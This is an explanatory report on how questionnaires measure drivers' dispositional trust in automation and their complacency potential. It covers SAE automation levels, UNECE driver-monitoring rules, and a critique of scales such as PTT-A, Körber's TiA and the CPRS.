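# Dispositional trust and complacency potential in drivers who supervise automation

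## What supervising drivers must do, and what trust and complacency mean

Dispositional trust is a person's lasting, general tendency to trust automation, which exists before they encounter a particular system. Complacency potential is a person's general tendency to watch a working machine less closely than the task requires. Psychologists measure both with short questionnaires in which people rate how much they agree with statements about machines. Much of the early research on complacency concerned pilots, but both ideas matter for driving because many new cars steer and hold their speed while a person remains responsible for noticing when the car makes a mistake. If a questionnaire could identify the drivers who will stop watching, carmakers and trainers could act before a crash. Researchers can test whether it does, but understanding the evidence requires knowing what the driver must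 do in each kind of car.

### Partial and conditional automation

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021): no automation (Level 0), driver assistance (1), partial automation (2), conditional automation (3), high automation (4) and full automation (5). A level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at Level 2 in town and at Level 3 on a motorway.

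Under partial automation, the car steers, accelerates and brakes. The driver does everything else, mainly watching the road and the car's behaviour and intervening when necessary. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from the education campaign PAVE, repeats SAE International's wording that people using these features are driving, even with their feet off the pedals and their hands idle, and must supervise constantly. Under SAE's definitions, a driver who stops monitoring the road is negligent but is still the driver.

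The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes rules by which many countries approve new cars, and its rules for Level 2 systems require the car to monitor its driver. Under the original text of *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a car moving faster than 10 km/h must prompt the driver to look back once their eyes have been off the driving scene for five seconds. Looking at the instrument panel counts as looking away. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 140 metres in five seconds. If the driver ignores the escalating warnings, the car must bring itself to a stop. The regulation acknowledges that the monitoring equipment detects physical signs of disengagement and cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is wandering. Researchers who use eye trackers face the same limitation.

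The drafters worry because the better a system performs, the more likely drivers are to expect it always to work, and the less they supervise it over time. Current Level 2 systems perform well. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes one that can take a car through city streets from start to destination, though its driver must still pay attention and keep both hands on the wheel. In 2026 a UN working party adopted draft amendments to Regulation 171 that extend hands-off driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative objected that the change might bring such systems too close to automated driving proper.

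In conditional automation (Level 3), the system takes over monitoring the road as well as driving. SAE International's (2021) one-page chart of the levels states the Level 3 driver's duty in one line: "When the feature requests, you must drive". UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers one such feature, automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a physical barrier between directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. While active, the system does the driving and must manage every situation, including its own failures. The drafters plainly expected people to do other things meanwhile, since the car must shut off any on-board display in use for another activity as soon as it issues a "transition demand", the request to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car carries out a manoeuvre to minimise risk. National traffic law still determines what the driver may do while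 the system is driving.

Level 3 is still arriving in some markets. Volkswagen obtained a permit in October 2026 to test it on public roads in the Chinese city of Hefei, but the permit does not let the company sell such cars (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). Many experiments on trust have already put people in simulators with conditional automation. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, for example, repeatedly asked drivers about their trust during a simulated automated drive. In the first of their two experiments, every driver went through a system-initiated takeover.

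The same eye-tracking result means different things at different levels of automation. Suppose a driver looked at the road for 60 per cent of a motorway trip. Under partial automation (Level 2), much of the other 40 per cent is a lapse, apart from mirror checks and the like. Under conditional automation (Level 3), the driver is allowed to look away and may have done nothing wrong. So if people with high trust scores look at the road less in a Level 3 simulator, the finding shows that they look away more when they are allowed to. Showing that they would also do so when required to watch the road takes a further argument or a Level 2 experiment.

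### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

Most research on drivers' trust starts from the definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which describes trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. Trust is not needed where nothing can go wrong or the person has nothing to lose. Participants in a driving simulator know that a crash will not hurt them, which is one reason to treat simulator findings on trust with some care.

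Other writers had defined trust as a willingness to take a risk, or as the risky act itself. Lee and See distinguish trust from both, using a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a driver's belief that the car holds its lane well in daylight contributes to trust, which is an attitude. Trust makes the driver inclined to let the car steer on the way home, and reliance is the act of letting it steer.

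Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. People who trust a system may leave it off because they have no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. A driver who thinks poorly of the lane keeping may still rely on it for a few seconds while looking for a dropped phone, and another who trusts it completely may steer by hand because they enjoy it.

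Questionnaires measure trust, which is an attitude, while eye trackers, pedals and steering wheels record behaviour. A researcher who uses glances away from the road as a measure of trust is assuming that the two are linked, which needs to be tested.

Lee and See also define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Overtrust is an attitude, whereas overreliance is the behavior of letting the system do more than it can do safely. A driver can also trust the car to keep its distance but not to steer, a difference that a single overall trust score hides.

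### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Stephen Marsh and Mark Dibben proposed in 2003 that trust in technology has dispositional, situational and learned layers. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in automation*, arrived at the same three layers after examining 101 papers with 127 experiments in which people worked with an automated system towards a goal. Although their model was not specific to cars, driving researchers have widely adopted it, and *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) restates the layers for drivers.

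Suppose a driver called Ruth is about to collect her first car with partial automation. She follows her satnav without questioning it and generally expects machines to work. This general expectation is her dispositional trust. She has it before she uses the new car, and it would be much the same if she were about to use an automatic pharmacy. Researchers have linked this layer of trust to age, gender, culture and personality, and questionnaires on propensity to trust are designed to measure it.

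Before her first drive, Ruth reads the manual, and a colleague tells her that the car brakes late behind lorries. She now has expectations about this particular car, which *Trust in automated vehicles* calls initial learned trust. Once she starts driving, she adds to or corrects them based on what she sees the car do, and her trust becomes dynamic learned trust.

One wet evening she reaches roadworks where old and new lane markings cross. For half a minute she trusts the car less than she did a mile earlier, though her overall opinion of it has not changed. This is situational trust, which depends on the weather, the road, the manoeuvre and her own state at that moment. If the car now steers towards the wrong line, her dynamic learned trust will fall too. Situational trust affects learned trust in this way, event by event. The model is hardest to apply where the two meet, because researchers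 draw the border between them in different places, and some have proposed revising the model for that reason.

A 2015 on-road study by Matthias Beggiato and colleagues, the worked case in *Trust in automated vehicles*, shows how fast the learned layer of trust can form. Fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, read the relevant part of the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth, with no substantial falls. However, their mental picture of the system no longer included limitations that they had read about but never met on the road. Ruth could likewise reach a high, stable level of trust on a commute without roadworks. *Trust in automated vehicles* therefore argues that researchers should measure a driver's experience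 by the number of different situations met rather than by kilometres driven.

The layers also make trust harder to measure. If Ruth fills in a trust questionnaire after her fifth drive, her single score will combine her disposition, what she has learned about this car and perhaps the fright at the roadworks. How much each contributes depends on when she answers and how the questions are worded.

### Complacency, and how anyone would know

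Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and found that definitions varied but shared three conditions. A person is monitoring an automated system, checks it less often than some optimal or normative rate, and as a result fails in some way, such as by missing a fault or responding late.

Some cases clearly meet all three conditions. Lee and See recount how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. No standard of watchkeeping would allow a crew to go a day without checking the ship's position. The first condition also means that looking away cannot be complacency in this sense while conditional automation is driving and has issued no request, because the driver has no duty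 to monitor then. A Level 3 driver can still overrely on the car, for instance by falling asleep and missing the request to take over.

The second condition is a problem because many experiments never measured how often people checked the automation. The researchers made it fail, saw that some participants missed the failure or reacted slowly, and called those participants complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because even a person who monitors perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the fault occurs. It is also circular to call a miss complacency and then use complacency to explain it. They argued that researchers must work out how often an ideal operator would check and then show that the real operator checked less often.

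Ruth's driving on two days shows how the missed-failure test and the monitoring test can disagree. On Monday she glances at her mirror for one second, as any instructor would want, and the car loses the lane during that second. She catches it late, so she was complacent by the missed-failure test but not by the monitoring test. On Tuesday she reads messages for four seconds out of every ten and nothing goes wrong, so she was complacent only by the monitoring test.

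Moray and Inagaki have the stronger argument in principle, but their standard is hard to apply on a road. In a laboratory task with a few gauges, the experimenter sets how quickly each gauge changes and can calculate a sensible rate of checking. Nobody has such a figure for a motorway, where the right rate varies with traffic, speed, weather and the particular system. The five seconds in Regulation 171 are a legal trigger for a warning and are not described there as an optimum. Driving researchers therefore mostly compare drivers with each other, or automated driving with manual driving. These comparisons can show that one group watches less than another, but not that either watches too little.

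Complacency also differs from a decline in vigilance. People who watch for rare signals tend to miss more of them, or notice them more slowly, the longer they watch. This happens even with a single dull task and no automation. Complacency concerns where people direct their attention, and Parasuraman and Manzey found it when people had several tasks at once and manual tasks competed with the automated one. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people with other tasks missed more failures when the automation was highly and constantly reliable, but its reliability made no difference for people with nothing else to do. A driver who misses a hazard after two hours on an empty motorway may have become less vigilant. Complacency is the likelier explanation if the driver misses it in the tenth minute while choosing music. Both can occur on a long drive with a phone within reach, and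 a late reaction alone does not show which one caused it.

### Reading the numbers

Most of the evidence consists of correlations. A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures rise and fall together across people, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Its square gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. If trust scores correlate at 0.30 with time spent looking away, the square is 0.09, so the scores do not account for 91 per cent of the variation in looking away. Correlations from small samples are also harder to distinguish from chance. With 30 drivers, a correlation must reach about 0.36 in either direction to pass the usual test of whether it is more than chance.

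Two further figures describe the questionnaire itself. Internal consistency, usually given as Cronbach's alpha, shows how well the items hang together. For *k* items with an average correlation *r̄* between them, the standardised form is

α = *k r̄* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r̄*).

Six items with an average correlation of 0.40 give an alpha of 0.80, and so do twelve items with an average correlation of only 0.25. A long questionnaire can therefore have an acceptable alpha even when its questions are only loosely related. Many researchers treat 0.70 as the minimum.

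Retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions, weeks or months apart. Alpha is not a substitute, since a questionnaire about today's mood may have an excellent alpha but poor retest reliability. A measure of dispositional trust needs high retest reliability because a disposition should be stable from month to month. High retest reliability would suggest a problem with a measure of situational trust, which should vary with the situation.

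## Questionnaires on the general tendency to trust automation

A driver can fill in a questionnaire on dispositional trust before ever using her new car. Psychologists took much of the theory behind these questionnaires, and some of the wording, from earlier research on trust between people. This explains some odd features of the scales, such as statements about whether machines mean well.

### From trust in people to trust in machines

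In 1967 the psychologist Julian Rotter published a questionnaire on how far people trust others in general. Rotter (1980), in *Interpersonal trust, trustworthiness, and gullibility*, described this kind of trust as a "generalized expectancy" that one can rely on what other people or groups say, promise or write. Expectations about particular people spread to whole groups, including people one has never met, and become something like a personality trait. One statement in the questionnaire is "Parents usually can be relied upon to keep their promises". Another is that one should be cautious with strangers until they have shown that they deserve trust. Neither statement concerns a particular parent or stranger, so the answers mostly describe the respondent.

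Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, named this trait the propensity to trust. In their model, an employee's trust in a manager depends on this propensity and on how much ability, benevolence and integrity the employee sees in the manager. Ability means having the skills for the matter at hand, benevolence means wanting to do the employee good for reasons other than profit, and integrity means keeping to principles the employee finds acceptable.

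Before the employee knows anything about the manager, trust can depend only on propensity. Mayer and colleagues expected propensity to matter later too, when the evidence is mixed. If a manager is generous to one employee but treats everyone else badly, whether the favoured employee trusts the manager depends partly on how trusting that employee is in general. However, propensity cannot explain trust by itself, because the same person trusts some colleagues more than others. Likewise, a score for general trust in machines cannot explain why Ruth trusts her satnav more than her car's lane keeping.

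Later research on trust between people, the field where the idea of dispositional trust began, supports this caution by showing that disposition is one influence among many. Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *How and why humans trust*, pooled 338 works and found that characteristics of the person trusting, the person trusted and the setting all played a part. In the experiments, the best predictors of how trustworthy someone seemed were that person's reputation and closeness to the participant.

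The model is also hard to apply to machines because Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition of trust to a party that seems to act "with volition", or by its own will, and few drivers would say that a lane-keeping system has a will. Lee and See's definition has no such restriction. Many questionnaire designers nevertheless kept benevolence and integrity from the model, along with ability.

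### Three short scales

In *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*, Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013) used a six-item scale called Propensity to Trust Machines. People directly rate their trust, including whether they usually trust machines until they have a reason not to and whether their tendency to trust machines is high. The scale takes about a minute, but it relies on people knowing how trusting they are. Someone who calls their tendency "high" must be comparing themselves with other people, but the scale doesn't specify whom. The word "machines" is also broad, so one person may think of a dishwasher and another of an autopilot.

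Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (2019) has 19 items, which HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists in full. Three of them measure propensity to trust:

- "One should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems" (agreement lowers the score)
- "I rather trust a system than I mistrust it"
- "Automated systems generally work well"

Three of the 19 items in Körber's questionnaire measure the propensity to trust. The other 16 concern the particular system, its developers and the respondent's experience with similar systems, so averaging all 19 mixes dispositional trust with learned trust. Researchers interested in disposition have to score the three propensity items separately, using the subscale Körber provided.

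Körber's scale has only three items, so by the formula for alpha given earlier, they must correlate at 0.44 on average to reach 0.70, whereas fourteen items need an average of only 0.14. The item about being careful may also correlate weakly with the other two, since a driver can believe that automated systems generally work well and still think it wise to be careful with a new one.

That item closely resembles older ones about people. Rotter's questionnaire had an item advising caution with strangers, and an eight-item scale by Mayer and Davis includes the statement "One should be very cautious of strangers". In *Do you still trust me?* (2020), Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues gave the Mayer and Davis scale to 49 students. They dropped this item and another about staying alert because both lowered the scale's internal consistency. The remaining six items reached an alpha of only 0.68. Among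 these students, favouring caution was not closely related to the other signs of low trust. A small study of trust in people is weak evidence about Körber's item, but it is a reason to check that item in each new sample.

Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database judged that the development of Körber's questionnaire met 8 of their 13 criteria. Among other shortcomings, they found that Körber had too few participants for the number of items in the initial set and did not test again how the final items grouped together. Körber added two items after finishing the analysis, so the reviewers' ratings do not cover them.

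Sarah Jessup and colleagues suspected that broad words such as "technology" make trust questionnaires less predictive. They adapted an existing scale of propensity to trust technology by replacing "technology" with "automated agent". Fifty-five people completed the original scale, the adapted scale and the CPRS, the older questionnaire on complacency potential. They then played an investment game with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and the researchers treated the size of their bets as trusting behaviour. Only the adapted scale predicted both how trustworthy people found the robot and how much they bet.

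Gibson and colleagues cite evidence of this kind for the general rule that items closer to a situation better predict trust in that situation. A questionnaire about "partially automated cars" would probably predict trust in such cars better than any of the scales above, but many of its answers would reflect what people had already heard about those cars, so it would measure initial learned trust rather than a disposition.

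Changing the wording carries a second risk. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines a popular scale of trust in particular systems, cautions that researchers can easily invalidate a tested questionnaire by altering parts of it. Jessup and colleagues guarded against this by comparing their version with the original, but many researchers who change a word don't make that comparison.

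### Expecting machines to be perfect

Some people may trust machines because they believe machines do not make mistakes. Psychologists call this belief the perfect automation schema. They proposed that people who hold it lose more trust after an error, because the error contradicts what they expected.

*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Huber, Lee, Merritt et al., 2015) presented the first questionnaire written to test this proposal. One part measures high expectations, with statements that automated systems rarely make mistakes. The other measures all-or-none thinking, such as the belief that a system is useless if it makes one mistake. In two studies, people answered the questionnaire, worked with automated aids that sometimes made mistakes, and reported their trust.

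The two parts hardly correlated. People who scored high on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after errors, while high expectations showed no such link. Huber and colleagues concluded that they had probably measured two separate things and that all-or-none thinking was the better measure of the schema. High expectations look more like ordinary propensity to trust. Later studies fit this reading. People with high expectations trusted the automation more, both when working with a simulated robot and when, as F-16 pilots, they judged a system that automatically prevents collisions with the ground, but all-or-none thinking had no such relation to trust.

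All-or-none thinking could therefore matter for drivers in a way that general trust scores don't measure. Two drivers may trust their lane keeping equally at first. After it lets the car drift towards the kerb once, one switches it off for good and the other carries on as before. The first driver may lose a useful system, but the second is more likely to rely on it too much.

Gibson, Capiola and colleagues reported, however, that the 2015 scale had poor internal consistency, and they wrote an updated version with acceptable consistency. The two versions were similar in how well they predicted perceived trustworthiness, the intention to rely on a system and willingness to endorse its use.

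### How the PTT-A scale was built

In *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology*, Scholz, Kraus and Miller (2024) set out to create parallel scales for trust in machines (PTT-A) and trust in people (PTT-H), so that any difference in the results would come from the object of trust and not from the wording. They started with 52 existing scales, 27 about people and 25 about automation, which contained 609 items in total.

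Before sorting the items, they settled on four facets of propensity. Three of them, competence, benevolence and integrity, come from the line of work represented by Mayer and colleagues, with competence replacing ability. The fourth, trusting stance, is a general willingness to accept uncertainty, choose trust and feel good about doing so. Someone can have a trusting stance without a high opinion of machines, just as a person may lend tools to a new neighbour they know nothing about.

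Only 315 of the 609 items fitted one of these facets or expressed trust in general terms. Many of the others measured something else, such as enjoyment of using a system, so a good part of what researchers have published as trust measurement may not measure trust.

The team next sorted the items within each facet into themes. Under competence, for instance, they separated statements that automated systems are capable from statements that they have sound knowledge. Four experts rated how well each item captured its theme, and the team kept the best. They also simplified clumsy wording, toned down extreme statements and reversed some items so that agreement meant low trust. They wrote new items for four themes that had no suitable one. This left 47 items: 15 on trusting stance, 13 on competence, 10 on integrity and 9 on benevolence. Each had one version about humans and another about automated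 technological systems.

Members of an online panel in Britain answered the questionnaires in three waves between July and September 2021. The researchers removed people who failed attention checks, answered too fast or gave the same answer throughout, leaving 669 of the 815 who had finished. The average age of these 669 was about 51, and 53 per cent were men. The sample is broader than the student groups in many psychology experiments, although people who join online panels may be more comfortable with technology than the average driver.

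From the 47 items, the team built a 14-item scale and a 6-item short form. They dropped items that correlated weakly with the rest or were nearly redundant with another item. The 14-item scale covers every theme, and both versions balance positive and negative statements. The short form has two items on competence, two on benevolence and integrity together, and two on trusting stance. Scores on the 14 items correlated at 0.96 with the general factor from the full pool, and scores on the 6 items at 0.92. A researcher who has only a minute with a driver therefore loses little by using the short form. These correlations are somewhat inflated, since the items in both versions also belong to the full pool.

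Some participants answered the 14 items again in August 2022, about a year after the first wave, which is a long interval for a retest. Scholz and colleagues judged the retest reliability acceptable and comparable to that of agreeableness, a well-established personality trait.

A retest correlation shows only that people keep roughly the same rank order. If news of a fatal crash lowered everyone's score by half a point, the correlation would not change. Propensity can also shift at particular times of life. Van der Werff, Freeney and Lance (2019), in *A trait-state model of trust propensity*, studied people going through career transitions and found that their propensity to trust had both a stable and a changeable part. The study did not concern trust in machines, but getting a first automated car might be a similar transition.

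### Why one score

A scale with four facets could give four scores or one. To decide, Scholz and colleagues fitted six statistical models to the answers. The simplest assumed a single tendency behind all 47 items, while others assumed two, three or four related tendencies. The bi-factor model struck the best balance between fit and simplicity. It divides each answer into three parts:

answer = *a* × general trust + *b* × facet + remainder.

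Here *a* and *b* are loadings, which show how strongly the item reflects each source. For example, a person may agree that automated systems are very capable because they trust machines in general, because they rate machines' competence highly in particular, or for reasons specific to that statement. The model treats general trust and the facets as unrelated, so a facet represents only what its items share after general trust is removed.

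General trust accounted for 66 per cent of the variation that it and the four facets explained together. For machines, a typical item had a loading of 0.59 on general trust, which therefore explained about 35 per cent (0.59 squared) of the variation in answers to that item. When the researchers scored each facet without first removing general trust, the median correlation between facets was 0.78, so people who thought machines competent mostly thought them well-meaning too.

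The four facets have so much in common that separate scores would largely repeat each other. Once general trust is removed, what remains of each facet is hard to interpret and may partly reflect how the items are phrased. Scholz and colleagues therefore recommend one overall score, which is sound advice for anyone using the 14 or 6 items. The evidence that the bi-factor model describes how trust is structured in the mind is weaker. All six models fitted acceptably, and bi-factor models often fit best in such comparisons because they are flexible. The full pool's alpha of 0.96 adds little evidence, since a questionnaire that long easily reaches a high alpha.

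The researchers also tested six items that asked directly about trust, including "My tendency to trust automated technological systems is high". These items did not fit a model with a single underlying tendency, and the researchers set them aside. Merritt's items are similar in style but not identical, so her scale may do better. Still, asking people how trusting they are does not guarantee a cleaner measure than asking what they believe about machines.

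### Trust in people compared with trust in machines

Scores on the PTT-A (trust in machines) and the PTT-H (trust in people) correlated at 0.45, so they share about a fifth of their variation. If both follow a bell curve, about 65 of every 100 people with above-average trust in people will also have above-average trust in machines, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. A carmaker that used a questionnaire about trust in people to find drivers who trust machines would often pick the wrong ones.

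Scholz and colleagues interpret the correlation as support for a hierarchy in which trust in people is the broader trait and trust in machines develops from it through experience with technology. Other explanations fit the correlation equally well. A cheerful outlook could raise both kinds of trust. The method could also have produced the correlation, because people answered matching statements on the same five-point scale in the same session.

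The two tendencies' relationships with other traits give better evidence that they differ. Only PTT-A was related to affinity for technology, an inclination to seek out and explore technical systems, and only PTT-H was related to honesty and humility. The researchers had also expected anxious, emotional people to trust both humans and machines less, but emotionality had no significant relation to PTT-A.

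The study tested whether PTT-A had predictive value by showing participants videos, each under a minute long, of two service robots. TIAGo looks somewhat human, and Lio looks more like an animal. Participants rated how trustworthy each robot seemed and whether they would use it. PTT-A predicted these ratings better than PTT-H did.

Across all the outcomes, adding PTT-A to PTT-H explained 1 to 17 per cent more of the variation. A gain of 17 per cent is useful, but 1 per cent makes no practical difference. Adding PTT-A to affinity for technology explained 1 to 8 per cent more. This is the harder test, because researchers could simply use an existing short questionnaire about interest in technology instead.

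The team also used a trust game, in which a player has £10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The amount sent is tripled, and the partner may send some back or keep everything. Participants imagined playing once with a stranger and once with an unfamiliar robot. The researchers predicted that PTT-H would matter more with the stranger and PTT-A more with the robot. Both scores predicted how much people sent, but neither was a stronger predictor for its matching partner.

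Scholz and colleagues suggest that the imagined robot was not vivid enough. They may be right, but the result could also mean that the game mostly measures willingness to risk money, whoever the partner is. PTT-A had a clear advantage when people rated their opinions about robots on a scale, much as they had answered the PTT-A items. The advantage disappeared in the game, which was the only outcome that resembled a decision, although no money changed hands.

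None of these outcomes involved driving. Participants watched a robot introduce itself and had no shared task, nothing to monitor and no failure to catch. The researchers list the focus on robots as a limitation and recommend tests with automated driving. The study shows that PTT-A scores relate to first impressions of an unfamiliar machine. Ruth's first impression of her car might also relate to her score, but the study did not test whether scores predict behavior such as her glances at the road after a month of commuting.

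### Can people judge whether a machine means well?

One objection to including benevolence and integrity is that a car has no intentions, so a statement about its goodwill may make no sense to the person answering. Some people will tick the middle box and others will guess, which will add noise to the scores. Mayer and colleagues restrict trust to parties with a will of their own, which supports this objection.

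After the other tasks, Scholz and colleagues asked participants whether they felt able to answer the benevolence and integrity items about technology. Participants regarded about 35 per cent of these items as unanswerable, which substantially supports the objection.

The researchers nevertheless kept such items in the scale. Participants' answers to the supposedly unanswerable items were not random and resembled their answers to the rest. The researchers also reached the same conclusion on every hypothesis when they repeated their analyses with only the six items that at least 75 per cent of participants considered answerable. They suggest that people attribute social qualities to machines automatically and deny doing so only when asked to think about it. Earlier experiments in which people treated computers somewhat like other people give this some support. Keeping the items also has a practical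 advantage, because a "not applicable" option leaves gaps in the data that many standard methods handle badly.

This reply answers the objection that the responses are noise, but it does not show that people judge a machine's benevolence. Someone who likes technology may agree with any favourable statement about it, which would also produce consistent answers that correlate with the competence items. If the conclusions stay the same when the analysis is repeated without most of the disputed items, those items do little harm but may also add little to the measure.

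Two items in Körber's questionnaire, "The developers are trustworthy" and "The developers take my well-being seriously", are about a carmaker's engineers, who do have intentions, so a driver can answer them without imagining that the car cares. However, these items measure learned trust in a particular company, so they cannot replace the benevolence items in a scale of general disposition.

### Scale work in 2025 and 2026

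McGrath and colleagues (2025) cite a review that counted 30 scales for aspects of trust in technology. Researchers are still developing new ones. For example, Dragostinov, Jang and colleagues repeatedly surveyed experts to agree on items for another propensity scale. With so many scales in use, two studies that both report "propensity to trust" may have used quite different questions.

*How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "propensity to trust" broadly. It aims to help researchers interpret scores on the Human-Computer Trust Scale, which it describes as a measure of that propensity. The scale's nine items cover competence, benevolence, perceived risk and structural assurance, which is the belief that laws or other safeguards protect the user. The study combined surveys of 711 people about police facial recognition and 227 people about paying by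 face or other biometric means. Participants watched a short video about the system and then rated it, so in this report's terms they reported initial learned trust. This can differ from a general tendency to trust automation, since someone who trusts machines in general may well distrust police facial recognition.

The study does address how to interpret a given score, which is a problem for all these questionnaires. After the nine items, participants chose one of seven descriptions of their trust, from complete distrust to complete trust. In the payment surveys, people who chose neighbouring descriptions often had scores too similar to tell apart, so the researchers merged the seven descriptions into four groups. They then placed the boundaries between score bands midway between neighbouring groups.

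Beltrão and colleagues treat moderate to high trust as desirable and the very highest scores as a possible sign of overtrust. A score doesn't measure what the system can do, so it cannot reveal overtrust by itself, and they accept that each score needs interpreting in context. The boundaries match scores to the words people would use for their own trust. To set a boundary that identified drivers at risk of overreliance, researchers would need to know how drivers with each score later behaved at the wheel.

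## Questionnaires on complacency potential

Someone who trusts machines may still watch them carefully, so a trust score doesn't show how closely a driver will supervise a car. Psychologists wrote questionnaires on complacency potential to measure this more directly. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a framework for studying human factors in cybersecurity, lists two of them as tools for measuring complacency: the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale (CPRS) of 1993 and the revised questionnaire of 2019 (AICP-R). The two differ in content, though they look like an old and a new version of one measure. Most of the CPRS is about liking and trusting technology, and only half of the AICP-R is about watching it.

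### How Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman built the CPRS

*Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, 1993) drew on pilots' reports of their own mistakes. In one report, air traffic control told a crew to descend to 24,000 feet by a certain point. The captain entered a new cruising altitude and speed in the flight computer, which erased the restriction. Neither pilot noticed in time, and the aircraft crossed the point 1,000 feet too high. The captain blamed the crew's confidence that the aircraft would meet any restriction they had programmed.

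Singh and colleagues thought that such confidence leads to complacent behaviour only when it coincides with conditions such as heavy workload, fatigue or unfamiliar equipment. They called this attitude "complacency potential" and set out to measure it separately from the behaviour.

They explained the attitude using the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which people accept a first impression without much thought because nothing depends on it, then fail to reconsider it when something later does. For example, a pilot may skip checklist items for years without trouble before a skipped item matters. On this account, complacency potential comes partly from experience, so a CPRS score may reflect a person's history with machines as well as their temperament.

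The team collected 100 statements about the benefits and costs of automation from incident reports, existing scales of attitudes to computers, and talks with engineers and psychologists. Four readers who knew the incident reports picked the 20 statements that seemed most relevant. Sixteen of these counted towards the score, and four were fillers to check for careless answering. After a trial with ten volunteers, 139 students at the Catholic University of America, with an average age of 20, completed the questionnaire.

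People rate each statement from 1 to 5, so total scores can range from 16 to 80. The students averaged about 58, well above the midpoint of 48, and nobody scored below 40. A student who scored below average could therefore still view automation quite favourably.

The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike. They found five groups. One reflected general attitudes, with statements such as "I often use automated devices". They proposed that the other four were components of complacency, which is why later writers usually describe the CPRS as having four factors:

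- confidence (four statements), for example that CT scans give reliable diagnoses
- reliance (three), for example that cash machines protect accounts against dishonest people
- trust (three), for example that bank transfers have become safer with computers
- safety (two), one about cash machines and one about video recorders

Singh and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.90 for the whole questionnaire. Three months later, 44 of the students returned a second copy by mail, and the retest reliability was 0.87.

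The reported alphas are hard to believe. The two safety statements had a reported alpha of 0.95, which, by the formula given earlier, requires the answers to them to correlate at about 0.90. Students' preference for depositing money at a cash machine rather than with a teller would have had to match almost perfectly their preference for using a video recorder's timer rather than taping by hand.

The overall alpha of 0.90 also conflicts with the factor analysis. For *k* statements, standardised alpha cannot be higher than

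*k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − 1/λ).

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation in the answers follows the strongest pattern. Singh and colleagues reported 3.05 for the 16 scored statements. If they calculated it as usual, before rotating the factors, the ceiling is 0.72. That would still be acceptable for research, but it is well below 0.90.

The sample was also small for a factor analysis, with about seven students for each of the 20 statements. Anna Costello and Jason Osborne found in 2005 that factor analyses grouped statements correctly only 40 per cent of the time with five people per statement, and 60 per cent with ten. However, *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron's 2019 review of complacency research, reports similar results from another 175 students, which supports the CPRS.

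### Attitudes to technology

Most of the 12 statements in the four complacency groups are about whether machines are safe, reliable or better than people at some job, and none is about how often a person checks a machine. One statement is "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller". Another is about choosing computer-aided laser surgery over manual surgery to remove a tumour.

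The questionnaire's only statement about driving comes closest to describing monitoring. It describes someone who has set the cruise control below the speed limit but still worries, when passing a police speed trap, that the device isn't working properly. The statement is still about worry, though, and a driver could worry without looking at the speedometer or look at it just out of habit.

Some of the statements may also be true. A person who agrees that automatic landing systems have made flying safer gets a higher score for complacency potential, but a careful pilot could hold the same belief and still check the instruments every few seconds.

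Singh and colleagues argued that the CPRS measures something more specific than a general attitude, because scores correlated at only 0.05 with a scale of attitudes to microcomputers. But that scale covered the use of microcomputers for planning and decisions, so the result shows only that the CPRS does not measure attitudes to that use. To show that it measures a readiness to stop watching, they needed to compare scores with how people monitor automation. They acknowledged this and left it to later research to test whether scores predict behaviour.

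### High scorers in the laboratory

Researchers made that comparison with a simulated flight task, which Prinzel (2002) describes in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*. Participants simultaneously keep a marker on target, manage fuel, and monitor a system in which automation corrects most malfunctions. They have to notice the occasional malfunction that the automation misses.

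Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) used this task in the experiment on reliability mentioned earlier. The automation corrected 56 per cent of malfunctions for one group and 87.5 per cent for another. For a third group, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. People missed more failures when the rate was constant, whether it was high or low, and the effect appeared after about 20 minutes. In this experiment, the automation's consistency therefore mattered more than how many malfunctions it corrected. In a 1997 experiment, the same researchers moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, and people still missed failures.

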